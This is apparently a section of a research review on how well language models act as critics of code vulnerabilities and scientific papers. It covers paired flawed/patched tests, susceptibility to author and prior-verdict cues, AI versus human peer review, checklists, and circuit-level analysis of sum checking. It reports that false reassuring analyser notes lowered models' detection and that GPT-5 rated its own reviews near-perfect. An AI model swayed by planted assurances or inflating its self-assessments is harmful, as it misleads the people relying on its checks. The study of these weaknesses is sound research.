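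Huang and colleagues trained five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each model learned either to give a bare verdict or to explain its reasoning first. The explanations came from GPT-5.4, which wrote them knowing the right answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Sound code used in training | Explains its verdict | Flags when tested with unrelated code (flawed / sound) | Flags when tested with patches (flawed / patched) | Net score on patches |
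|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | No | 84.4% / 22.8% | 97.5% / 94.4% | 3.1 |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 61.2% / 26.7% | 63.4% / 59.7% | 3.7 |
| Patched versions | No | 77.1% / 74.9% | 72.4% / 62.5% | 9.9 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 50.3% / 48.2% | 49.3% / 43.0% | 6.3 |

The first row shows the main result. Qwen3-8B looked competent when trained and tested on unrelated code, with an F1 of 84%, but it flagged 94% of patches when given those instead. Its F1 fell only to 73%, which is about what it would have scored by flagging everything, because slightly more than half of the test functions were flawed. The other four models, trained the same way, flagged 94% or 95% of patches.

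Memory may have played a part. Both datasets contain the same flawed functions, so a model should catch a similar share in each test, yet Qwen3-8B caught 84% in one and 97% in the other. If Huang and colleagues split the two datasets into training and test portions separately, the model may have trained on many of the flawed functions that appeared in the patch test. It would then have recognised those functions and flagged the patched versions because they look almost the same. Missing a repair is a failure either way, but a model might raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar code.

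Training on explanations mostly made the model less likely to flag anything. False alarms on patches fell from 94% to 60%, but recall fell almost as far, from 97% to 63%. Explanations raised net scores on patches from 2–3 points to 3–6 across the five models trained on unrelated code, but lowered them from 5–11 points to 3–7 among the models trained on patches.

To test the effect of wording, Huang and colleagues rewrote the test functions in seven ways that didn't change what the code does, such as renaming functions and parameters or adding comments, blank lines and code that could never run. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points in the models that gave only a verdict, and by about one point at most in nearly all those that also explained it. That stability is a gain, but a model that can hardly tell flawed code from patched code has little accuracy to lose. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and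 colleagues (2025) report that a different design also performs steadily under such rewrites. Their system removes 68% to 91% of the code before a fine-tuned model judges the rest.

Huang and colleagues also expected models to do worse when a patch changed little text. They found this link for the models that gave bare verdicts, but it was very weak, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.07, which account for at most about half of one percent of the variation. After training on complete pairs, Qwen3-8B did have a lower net score where the versions were nearly identical (8) than where they differed most (28), but few pairs were in the second group. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes are harder for anyone to notice, including a human expert. The link is therefore poor evidence that the models judged code by its surface. The false alarms on patches are much stronger evidence,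 though only about small models.

### Frontier models on patched code

Stronger models also score low on these tests. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, pairs from six collections of C and C++ functions. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. The models got 6% to 25% of pairs right, depending on the model and collection. On a sample from PrimeVul, they got 7% to 18% right, which is not clearly better than GPT-4 did two years earlier.

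These are the results for 1,000 pairs drawn from the largest collection:

| Critic | Both right | Flags both | Clears both | Both wrong | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59% |
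| The invented critic | 20% | 60% | 5% | 15% | 5 | 63% |

GPT-5.2 ties for the highest F1 largely because it flagged both versions of most pairs. Heavy flagging is common. In an unpaired test of 150 code samples, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro called 60% of them vulnerable and Claude Opus 4.7 called 65%.

When the frontier models gave the two versions different verdicts, however, they did better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right version as flawed 90% of the time (17.7 out of 19.6), Grok 4.3 87% and GPT-5.2 85%, compared with only 65% for Qwen3-8B. But the three frontier models gave both versions the same verdict in 71% to 87% of pairs.

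Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models on the same 1,000 pairs. For 37 of them, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven of the 61 had extra training in security, and their net scores ranged from −3 to 4, which fits the TrapEval results.

A critic can understand the code and still give the same verdict twice. For *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each of 138 vulnerable functions contained enough information to decide if it was vulnerable. For 99 of them (72%), Claude answered that the decision depended on other parts of the program. One function, for example, reads the next character of a text without checking whether the text has ended, which is a bug unless the code that calls the function has already checked. If other collections are similar, a critic that refused to guess would get only about 28% of pairs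 right, not far above the best score in the table.

Patched code can also contain other bugs. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) examined 97 false alarms from their system and found that 17 pointed to real security concerns in the patched code. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked only whether a function contained a vulnerability, so a critic that correctly spotted a different bug in both versions would fail the pair. They had no human scores for comparison either.

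Even so, a better method can get many more of these pairs right. In Wang and Huang's system, several AI agents first work out what the code must guarantee and then check the code against those requirements. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that the system got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, far more than any single model that only read the function.

A dispute about a bug in the FreeBSD operating system shows why models should also be tested on patched code. Anthropic's Mythos model had found the bug, and AISLE, which sells AI security tools, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models it tried, some of them small, detected it too. A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE's models had flagged the vulnerable function in 18 of 18 attempts, but had also flagged the patched one in 12 of 18. Their recall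 was therefore 100%, but their net score was 33.

### Asking what the flaw is

A verdict alone doesn't show what the critic objects to. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 pairs of flawed and patched code from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in ten programming languages. The model listed every problem it found in each version. It got a pair right if it correctly explained the known bug in the flawed version and did not report that bug in the patched one. Other complaints did not affect the score.

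Scored this way, the model got 26, 27 or 33 of the 50 pairs right, depending on which of three single prompts it received. Liu and Böhme's own prompt, CREED, scored highest. With CREED, the model explained 39 of the bugs but wrongly repeated its complaint about the patched version in six cases. With the prompt that scored 27, it explained fewer bugs but never repeated a complaint after the bug had been fixed. GPT-5.4 decided whether each explanation matched the known bug, and Liu and Böhme rechecked every match by hand.

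These scores of 52% to 66% are not directly comparable with the 6% to 25% that Cichoń and Dmitruk found, because the models and functions differ, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap. With CREED, the model made about six reports per flawed function, so almost every function would have counted as flagged if any report were enough. Requiring the critic to report the particular bug is a stricter and more informative test of whether it follows deep structure, and a frontier model did fairly well on that test.

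One of the 50 bugs was in a login function that returned the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password. Programmers do this so attackers can't learn who has an account. But the function scrambled and compared the password only if the user existed, which took extra time, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the reply. With the other prompts, the model listed common weaknesses of login code and missed this one.

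CREED asks the model to state what the programmer was assuming, whether the assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. The model inferred that the programmer expected identical errors to make the two cases indistinguishable, then identified a difference in response times. An expert might reason the same way. The same model gave generic criticism when it was not asked for the assumption.

Misreading the code does not seem to be the main problem for larger models. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao had one of DeepSeek's models predict what short Python programs would output. They checked 337 of its statements about the programs' structure, and all were correct. Yet the model got only 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs right, even though its statements about that code were almost always correct too. It failed by overlooking things or misjudging whether they mattered. The smaller models in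 TrapEval did misread code. In one setting, another model compared a Qwen model's reasoning with GPT-5.4's and attributed 32% of the Qwen model's false alarms to mistakes about the order in which code runs.

### Authors, earlier verdicts and tool reports

Critics often know who wrote a piece of work, or what someone else thought of it, before they read it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied the prompt around it. They told eight models that the author was either a newly hired junior developer or a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown bugs. Other prompts made the task sound reassuring or alarming, or reported that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable.

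All eight models were susceptible to the cues. On average, the framing of the task had the largest effect (33.2%), followed by the earlier verdict (23.5%) and the author (18.4%). Most models flagged less code after a reassuring cue and more after an alarming one, but some did the opposite when the cue was about the author or the earlier verdict.

Some of this is sensible, since junior developers may well write more bugs and an earlier analysis is some evidence. But the cues did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, because recall and false alarms changed by nearly the same amount. For example, if learning that a junior developer wrote the code moved the invented critic from flagging 80% of flawed functions and 75% of repaired ones to flagging 90% and 85%, it would catch more bugs, but its net score would still be 5.

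Models that switched their verdict to "vulnerable" often could not identify the actual vulnerability, though the ten-word limit on explanations may have made that harder. Models were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to the cues on bugs that take reasoning to find as on bugs with a recognisable pattern. One would expect this if models rely on outside information when they can't work out the answer from the code.

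Names and reputations also affect how AI judges assess writing. Shahriar and colleagues describe earlier research in which language models rated the same paper higher when it was attributed to an elite institution. In other work, invented citations and the names of supposed experts swayed models regardless of the quality of the evidence.

People have similar biases. In a classic experiment, people who had just seen the number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 guessed 25%. But the participants were not experts checking work in their own field, so the experiment does not show whether a professional reviewer would resist such cues better than a model.

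Liu and Gao studied claims that a critic can check against the code it is given. They gave models 916 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, along with notes written like the output of an automated code analyser. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, or a check in the patched version as missing.

False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. So the models could often test a note against the code, but they did so much less when the note was reassuring. People who work with automated aids also tend to overlook problems the aid has not flagged.

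The model did better when it checked each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes were wrong. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help.

### Length, polish and tone

Length can distort a paired test because repairs usually add code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs, the patched version was longer 87.5% of the time, so a critic asked to choose the flawed version from each pair could be right that often just by picking the shorter one. Having the critic judge each version separately makes this shortcut less useful. A tester can also use pairs whose versions are similar in length, such as the 564 among those 1,000 that differ by less than 5%.

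With prose, a tester can control length, polish and tone. For the readmission study, the tester could write both the flawed and the repaired methods passages in two styles, one plain and one longer, polished and confident. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the flawed passages and 30% of the repaired ones in the plain style, for a net score of 50. If those figures fall to 60% and 10% in the polished style, the net score is still 50, and polish has made the critic less likely to flag passages whether or not they are flawed. If they become 60% and 30%, the net score drops to 30, which means polish has made the flaw harder for the critic to detect. A test that used only flawed passages would show the same fall from 80% to 60% in both cases. Practising statisticians should judge the same passages, since polished writing may mislead them too.

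## What AI reviewers write, compared with human reviewers

In a paired test, a critic judges a passage they are given. Someone reviewing a whole paper also has to choose what to criticize, and that choice is a clue to how they read. AI reviewers are often accused of following a generic checklist and asking for more baselines and datasets in nearly every review. Researchers comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers have mostly used indirect measures to test this, such as the number of technical terms in a review or the topics it covers. Few have checked whether complaints about one paper would apply equally well to another.

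### How specific the criticism is

The charge fits older models best. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with reviews by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, and used the reviewers' scores to class them as good, borderline or weak. A program then counted the tasks, methods, metrics, datasets and other technical terms named in each part of a review.

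On ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-4o named far fewer entities than humans did when listing weaknesses, and the gap widened as the papers got worse:

| Papers | Entities in human weakness sections | Entities in GPT-4o's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.12 | 3.70 | −59% |
| Borderline | 11.20 | 3.87 | −65% |
| Weak | 13.68 | 3.91 | −71% |

GPT-4o gave more praise than human reviewers did. When describing strengths, it named slightly more entities than they did for good papers (6.99 against 6.04) and about twice as many for weak papers (7.28 against 3.47). The other four models showed similar patterns.

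However, the number of entities in a review is a poor measure of its depth. A reviewer of the readmission study might write, "Compare the model with logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on a second hospital's data." That sentence contains many entities but would fit almost any paper that predicts something about patients. "The screen used the test patients' outcomes" contains fewer entities but identifies the flaw that invalidates the result. Longer reviews also contain more entities, whatever their quality.

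GPT-4o's numbers barely change between good and weak papers, which is more informative than the fact that they are low, because a critic with a fixed stock of complaints would make about as many about a bad paper as about a good one. But the comparison is biased towards the humans. The reviewers whose scores put a paper in the weak group also wrote the reviews that Li and colleagues counted, and a reviewer who gives a low score usually has to justify it. Some of the 50% rise in human criticism from good papers to weak ones would therefore appear even if the reviewers had judged quality badly.

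*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) measured generic criticism more directly and used newer models. GPT-5 and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout, were given the same instructions and reviewed 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. An automatic measure called GranuScore then rated how general the wording of each review was, with lower scores meaning finer detail.

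| Reviewer | Words per ICLR review | Generality, ICLR | Generality, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 454 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2,579 | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 70.1 | 73.0 |

The two open models wrote less specific criticism than the human reviewers, and GPT-5 wrote more specific criticism. The papers and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Specific criticism can still be wrong. For example, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations in the paper on porous materials and cited the exact numbers, but it was wrong about what they referred to.

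Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 break every review into separate concerns and grade how serious each one was. GPT-5's reviews covered 46% of the human concerns graded as essential, 34% of those graded as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. Llama 4 Scout's covered 22%, 23% and 1%. GPT-5's results suggest that it finds more than surface flaws, since a critic that saw only the surface would probably do best on minor matters, such as unclear labels and missing references. But essential concerns may also be easier to match because they are broader. For example, "The experiments do not support the main claim" is easier to match than a complaint about one axis of one graph.

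Length explains much of GPT-5's coverage. Its reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, against 11 in human reviews. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of concerns that one human typically raises, GPT-5 covered about as many human concerns as another human reviewer would. They averaged over every possible selection of that size, so a reviewer got no credit for listing its most serious concerns first.

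### Which complaints reviewers choose

A review can be detailed and still return to the same topics every time. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked at topics in reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model reviewed, without web access, the same 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 100 had been accepted as talks (orals), 100 had been accepted as posters and 100 had been rejected. The researchers used software to group weaknesses with similar meanings, then read the groups to identify 14 themes.

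Humans and models shared several major themes, but the models complained more often about insufficient comparison with baselines, and the humans complained more often about computing costs. On this evidence, both have stock complaints, though different ones. Missing baselines are the standard example of generic criticism, so the models' complaint seems to support the charge that AI reviews are generic, but one could also ask most machine-learning papers for a fuller account of their computing costs.

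The themes are also too broad to separate a routine complaint from a decisive one. Suppose a paper claims to be the first to solve a problem that a well-known method already solves. A reviewer who points out that the paper never tests that method has found a fatal flaw, but the complaint would fall under the same theme as a vague request for more baselines.

The models' ratings distinguished between papers less well than the human reviewers' ratings did. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human reviewers rated orals significantly higher than posters. The published test statistics are consistent with 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which is half the stated sample. If that was the actual sample, a randomly chosen accepted paper would be rated higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude, 69% with Gemini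 and 92% with human reviewers, counting ties as half.

The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions. Conferences also choose talks partly for interest and importance, so a critic could find every error in 200 sound papers and still not know which would make good talks.

Yang and colleagues classified the questions reviewers asked, as well as the weaknesses they listed. Gemma3-27B asked about ten questions per review and humans about three. The share of questions asking for a causal explanation or a justification was 5.6 percentage points higher for the model, and the share requiring the authors to connect several parts of the study was 13.5 points higher. The share pointing towards a concrete improvement was 5.9 points higher for humans. About the readmission study, a typical human question might be, "Could you repeat the analysis with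 the variables chosen from the training patients only?" A typical model question might be, "How do the choice of variables, the size of the cohort and the type of model jointly affect the result?" The authors could answer the second question at length without discovering the leak, even though it sounds deeper.

Fichtl and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that AI reviewers offered more guidance than humans. GPT-5 attached a proposed action to every weakness it raised, while humans did so for 69% of theirs. The AI reviewers more often proposed further experiments or analyses, and the humans more often asked for a clarification or a change to the text. An author who receives 36 proposed actions still has to work out which ones matter. The two studies also used different models, and Yang and colleagues coded questions while Fichtl and colleagues coded weaknesses.

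### Whether a well-built argument shows understanding

Gemma3-27B's criticisms were more fully argued than those of human reviewers, which might suggest that the model understood them better. Yang and colleagues scored the argument for each weakness from 1 to 5, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A bare claim scores 1. Adding evidence raises the score to 2, a reason that connects the evidence to the claim raises it to 3, support for that reason raises it to 4, and a response to a counterargument raises it to 5.

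A well-explained surface complaint can score higher than a comment that finds the leak, as two invented comments on the readmission study show. The comment that finds the leak reads, "The AUC is unreliable. The team chose its variables on all 400 patients." It scores 2 because it makes a claim and gives evidence. The surface complaint scores 5 and reads, "The sample is too small. It has only 400 patients, and small samples give unstable estimates, as many studies of prediction models have shown, although a larger group might have been hard to recruit."

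The "expert" prompt shows how easily a model can produce this kind of structure. Yang and colleagues called a weakness "expert-like" if it concerned a paper's concepts, significance or limitations and also gave a reason. In their sample of 600 papers, 8.8% of human weaknesses met that standard, compared with 11.6% of the model's under the ordinary prompt and 37.7% under the expert prompt. The model also raised fewer weaknesses under the expert prompt, at under 8 per paper instead of about 13. Since a change of prompt was enough for a small model to meet the standard four times as often as reviewers at a leading conference, the standard measures a way of writing.

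The scoring was unreliable. Gemma3-27B both wrote reviews and coded them, and it agreed with a human coder only 65% of the time on whether the reviewer gave a reason for a weakness (kappa 0.31). A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the human 89% of the time (kappa 0.73). Most differences between humans and the model kept the same direction when Yang and colleagues varied which model wrote and which model coded, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

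As with medical students, the length of an explanation is a poor guide to expertise. A specialist reviewing for other specialists may write only "selection before the split". Spelling out the argument is still useful because it gives the author reasons to check, but it doesn't make the complaint more likely to be right.

These results help explain why GPT-4o looked shallow and later models merely look different. The age of the model is only part of the explanation. Even a model as small as Gemma3-27B did better than human reviewers on argument, probably because models can supply arguments more easily than they can judge accurately which papers are weak. The best evidence that models themselves have improved is that GPT-5 did better than two open models on the same papers. Overall, the criticism that AI reviews are generic checklists holds for weaker models and is mostly out of date for the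 leading ones, whose complaints are specific but not always well chosen.

### Similar models and dissimilar experts

If models shared a checklist, they would all raise the same points. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests this outside machine learning. The researchers chose 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists from a pool of seven assessed each paper with a fixed questionnaire. GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same questions.

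One question asked for the paper's limitations as evidence. GPT-5 scored how much each pair of answers overlapped, from 0 to 4. The models' answers overlapped with one another substantially more than the experts' did. The experts tended to name different but compatible limitations, while each model's answer tended to include points found across the three experts' separate answers.

Some of the similarity comes from the study's design. The four models came from only two companies, and models from one company share much of their training. The judge was also one of the models under test. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields, where pairs of AI reviewers overlapped far more than pairs of humans. Similar reviews matter for oversight because models that notice the same things may also overlook the same things.

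The shared limitations don't resemble a novice's checklist. The models often pointed out that preserving tissue in formalin and wax damages its genetic material, which could hide a virus. That objection applies to any study that looks for a virus in such tissue, but a newcomer to the field would not know to raise it. The experts mentioned sample size, the classic surface complaint, while the models often did not.

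The models also had trouble with details spread across a paper. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of these when given the full texts, and the other two models found none, although GPT-5 also found five that the human had missed. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13 when given only the relevant passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. A model that loses track of details in a long text may instead list limitations typical of that type of study, and so write a generic review even though it is capable of a specific one.

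### Agreement with human reviewers as a standard

Many of these studies treat human reviews as the standard, so they count a difference from humans as a fault in the AI. But human reviewers also disagree with each other. Fichtl and colleagues found that a human reviewer of an ICLR paper raised, on average, 27% of the weaknesses that the paper's other reviewers raised. At *Nature Communications* the figure was 14%. GPT-5's reviews, which were much longer, covered 52% and 33%, respectively. An excellent reviewer could score low on this measure by raising weaknesses that the others missed.

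Scoring AI reviews by their agreement with human reviewers also favors generic criticism. Suppose three people review the readmission study, and all three mention the small sample but only one also spots the leak. An AI review that mentions only the sample agrees with all three, while one that mentions only the leak agrees with one. If none of the humans noticed the leak, an AI review that reports it gets no credit, and doing so may even lower its precision score.

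A fairer method is to ask specialists whether each complaint, from AI and human reviewers alike, is correct and how much it matters, without telling them who made it. This takes far more work than computing overlap, because someone has to read the paper closely enough to judge complaints that no human reviewer made. Overlap is still useful as a rough check, since a critic that almost never raises the same points as any human reviewer is probably not reading the paper well.

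### Checklists in expert hands

Trials with doctors suggest that checklists can help experts too, although the charge against AI reviewers assumes they are for people who don't understand the work. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested 15 cardiology fellows who had been reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for 8 to 11 years. The fellows interpreted 12 difficult ECGs and then checked their answers, in their own way for half of the ECGs and with a list of five items, such as the heart's rate and rhythm, for the other half.

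Checking without the list removed a net 3 of 148 errors (about 2%), while checking with it removed 26 of 134 (19%). The checklist always came second and the two halves used different ECGs, so practice or easier cases might explain part of the difference. The fellows said they already used something like a checklist for about two-thirds of the ECGs they read at work.

*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) later compared the checklist with a prompt to think analytically, tracking doctors' eye movements as they checked their ECG readings. Doctors made 0.27 corrections per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 with the prompt, and they examined the key features more closely when using the checklist. Telling doctors where to look helped more than telling them to think analytically, and Liu and Gao found much the same with language models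 that had to check notes about code.

Other trials were less encouraging. Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer (2014), in *Finding and fixing mistakes*, gave a checklist to 44 people ranging from medical students to cardiology fellows. Novices corrected 8.0% of their errors, intermediates 5.2% and experts 3.0%, but the differences were not statistically significant and there were only eight experts. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) tried two kinds of checklist, one meant to counter bias and the other to prompt doctors to use their knowledge of ECGs. Neither reduced errors overall, though they may have helped novices.

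In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, a checklist did not significantly help primary care paediatricians spot ECG abnormalities linked to sudden death. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have lacked the specialist knowledge to use it. A checklist can list which ECG intervals to examine, but the reader has to recognise whether an interval is abnormal.

A checklist can make auditors' judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment, the accounting researcher Karen Pincus had auditors assess the risk of fraud and gave some of them a questionnaire listing warning signs. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of signs. But when the case involved fraud, the auditors without it judged the risk better. One plausible reason is that a long list dilutes the few signs that matter with many reassuring ones.

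A later US auditing standard on fraud was intended partly to reduce a "checklist mentality" and make auditors consider each client's circumstances, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* tested a similar approach by prompting auditors to connect red flags to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. Auditors given this prompt identified more of the relevant fraud risks. They had to consider what the signs meant together, much as Chi's experts looked for the principle that connected the objects in a problem.

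Checklists also help experts find errors they would not think to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a small open model's answers to questions about their own papers. Without help, all ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted their work. Only one noticed invented details in the citations, because the model had got that scientist's name wrong. After working through a list of possible errors, between five and eight found false citation details, which a careful student could have caught. The scientists always used the list on a second look, so some of the gain may come from looking twice.

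### Checklists and rubrics given to AI

In the study of cancer viruses, different models also used the same questionnaire to judge whether each paper satisfied ten criteria for deciding that a microbe causes cancer. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it satisfied 8 of the criteria and Gemini 2.5 Flash all 10, including evidence that more exposure leads to more disease. Across the papers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano gave totals close to the experts', usually between 0 and 4.

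The researchers concluded that the Gemini models had understood the paper but interpreted the criteria too loosely. This is a kind of surface error, since a correlation between mice and cancer looks like evidence about exposure but can't establish it. The checklist can't be the cause, because the GPT models and the experts used the same one.

Scoring reviews against a rubric can also give a false impression of their quality. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade all the ICLR reviews for understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness. It gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 out of 7, with full marks on every dimension except conciseness. Human reviews averaged 3.5, and so did Llama 4 Scout's, even though Llama's scores for the papers were unrelated to the human reviewers' scores. GPT-5 may favour its own style. A long, orderly review can also score well on this rubric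 even if its main objection is wrong.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez describe a 2026 study by Haowen Li, Yoichi Ishibashi and Masafumi Oyamada that compared different instructions for AI reviewers. Official conference guidelines could bring the models' judgments closer to those of humans, while rigid rubric scoring could move them further away. One likely reason is that a rubric can give a fatal flaw too little weight. If a rubric has ten equally weighted items and the readmission study fails only the one on data leakage, it scores 90%, although its main result is worthless. A guideline that asks whether the evidence supports the main claim lets the reviewer base the overall judgment on that one flaw.

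Detailed instructions can greatly improve a critic's search for errors, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests. A checklist should also help with the omissions that every system in Litvak's study missed, because nothing in the text prompts a reader to notice a missing statement. Lists therefore seem to help AI critics most in deciding where to look, and least when they replace the critics' judgment of how much a finding matters.

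Whether a critic uses a checklist therefore reveals little about its expertise compared with how it checks each item. "Did any step before the final test use the test patients' outcomes?" is a sensible item for any review of a prediction study, but a critic can answer it reliably only by tracing the 400 patients through the methods section.

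## What happens inside a model when it checks work

A critic that correctly reports the leak in the readmission study may have traced the patients through the methods section or reacted to a familiar phrase, and its report looks equally expert either way. Paired tests help separate the two by changing the text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the computation. Most research on internals uses small models and simple tasks, so it is better evidence of how checking can go wrong than of how the leading critics work.

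### How researchers trace a verdict

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer has a dozen or more attention heads, which bring information to a token from earlier ones. For example, when the model processes the number in a conclusion, a head can bring forward the number from the equation above it. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together produce some behaviour.

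Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component influences the model's verdict. They run the model on two texts, save the component's activity from the first, and insert it while the model processes the second. If the verdict changes, the component influences it. Without this step, they would know only that the component is active when the model reports an error, which could be a coincidence.

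### Checking a sum without adding

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used these methods on four small models that judged solutions to one-step sums. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model has to judge whether it is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the conclusion or in both. They counted a model's answers as correct only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the valid version of the same solution.

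| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models usually caught "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" but usually missed "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Both contain the same wrong sum, but in the second the final answer matches it.

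Fewer than 0.1% of each model's internal connections were enough to reproduce its verdicts on errors that appeared in only the equation or only the conclusion. The important parts of these circuits include what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly from the number in the conclusion to the matching digits in the equation. If the equation wrongly gives 16 and the conclusion gives 13, these heads link the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, they link both pairs of digits, just as they do in a correct solution. This explains why the models can miss an error that appears in both places.

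Patching confirmed that the heads affect the verdict. The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with 16 in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six of its 336 heads with those from solutions where only the equation was wrong. The model then caught many more of the errors, and the other three models improved too. The researchers had amplified the inserted patterns about threefold, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict but doesn't measure how much they contribute at normal strength.

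When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right answer every time. But the consistency check took place in the middle layers, and the correct sum became fully readable from the models' hidden states only in the higher layers, so a model had already compared 16 with 16 by the time it worked out 13.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues made the sum available in an earlier layer. After the first digit of the equation's answer, Qwen-2.5-1.5B already predicts what the second digit should be. They took its hidden state at that point from layer 22 of 28 and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the consistent errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini also improved substantially, but Llama gained much less.

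Timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3-Mini's middle layers already contained some information about the correct sum, and it caught more consistent errors than any other model, as one would expect if timing mattered. But Qwen-2.5-Math's middle layers also contained some of this information, and it caught the fewest.

Comparing two numbers without adding is what this report calls a surface check. A model that can add but doesn't use the sum when checking resembles GPT-5 in the *FLAWS* experiment, which missed nearly half of the errors it had planted. A model with this weakness could miss a mistake that a paper repeats in its abstract, methods and results.

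These results are weak evidence that leading critics fail for the same reason. The models tested had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and had to answer one-step problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" can attend to that 13 from its lowest layers, so writing out the work could have much the same effect as the researchers' intervention. Current critics also find most of the planted errors in real mathematics, which they could hardly do by matching numbers alone.

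Matching one number against another is sometimes a good way to check work. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examines a model trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the model's written work reaches the target, 33 of its 576 attention heads attend to the target number, and disabling such heads can stop the model from verifying its answer. Comparing the two numbers is the right test here, provided the arithmetic is sound, because an answer is correct if it reaches the target.

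### Diagnoses and bugs inside larger models

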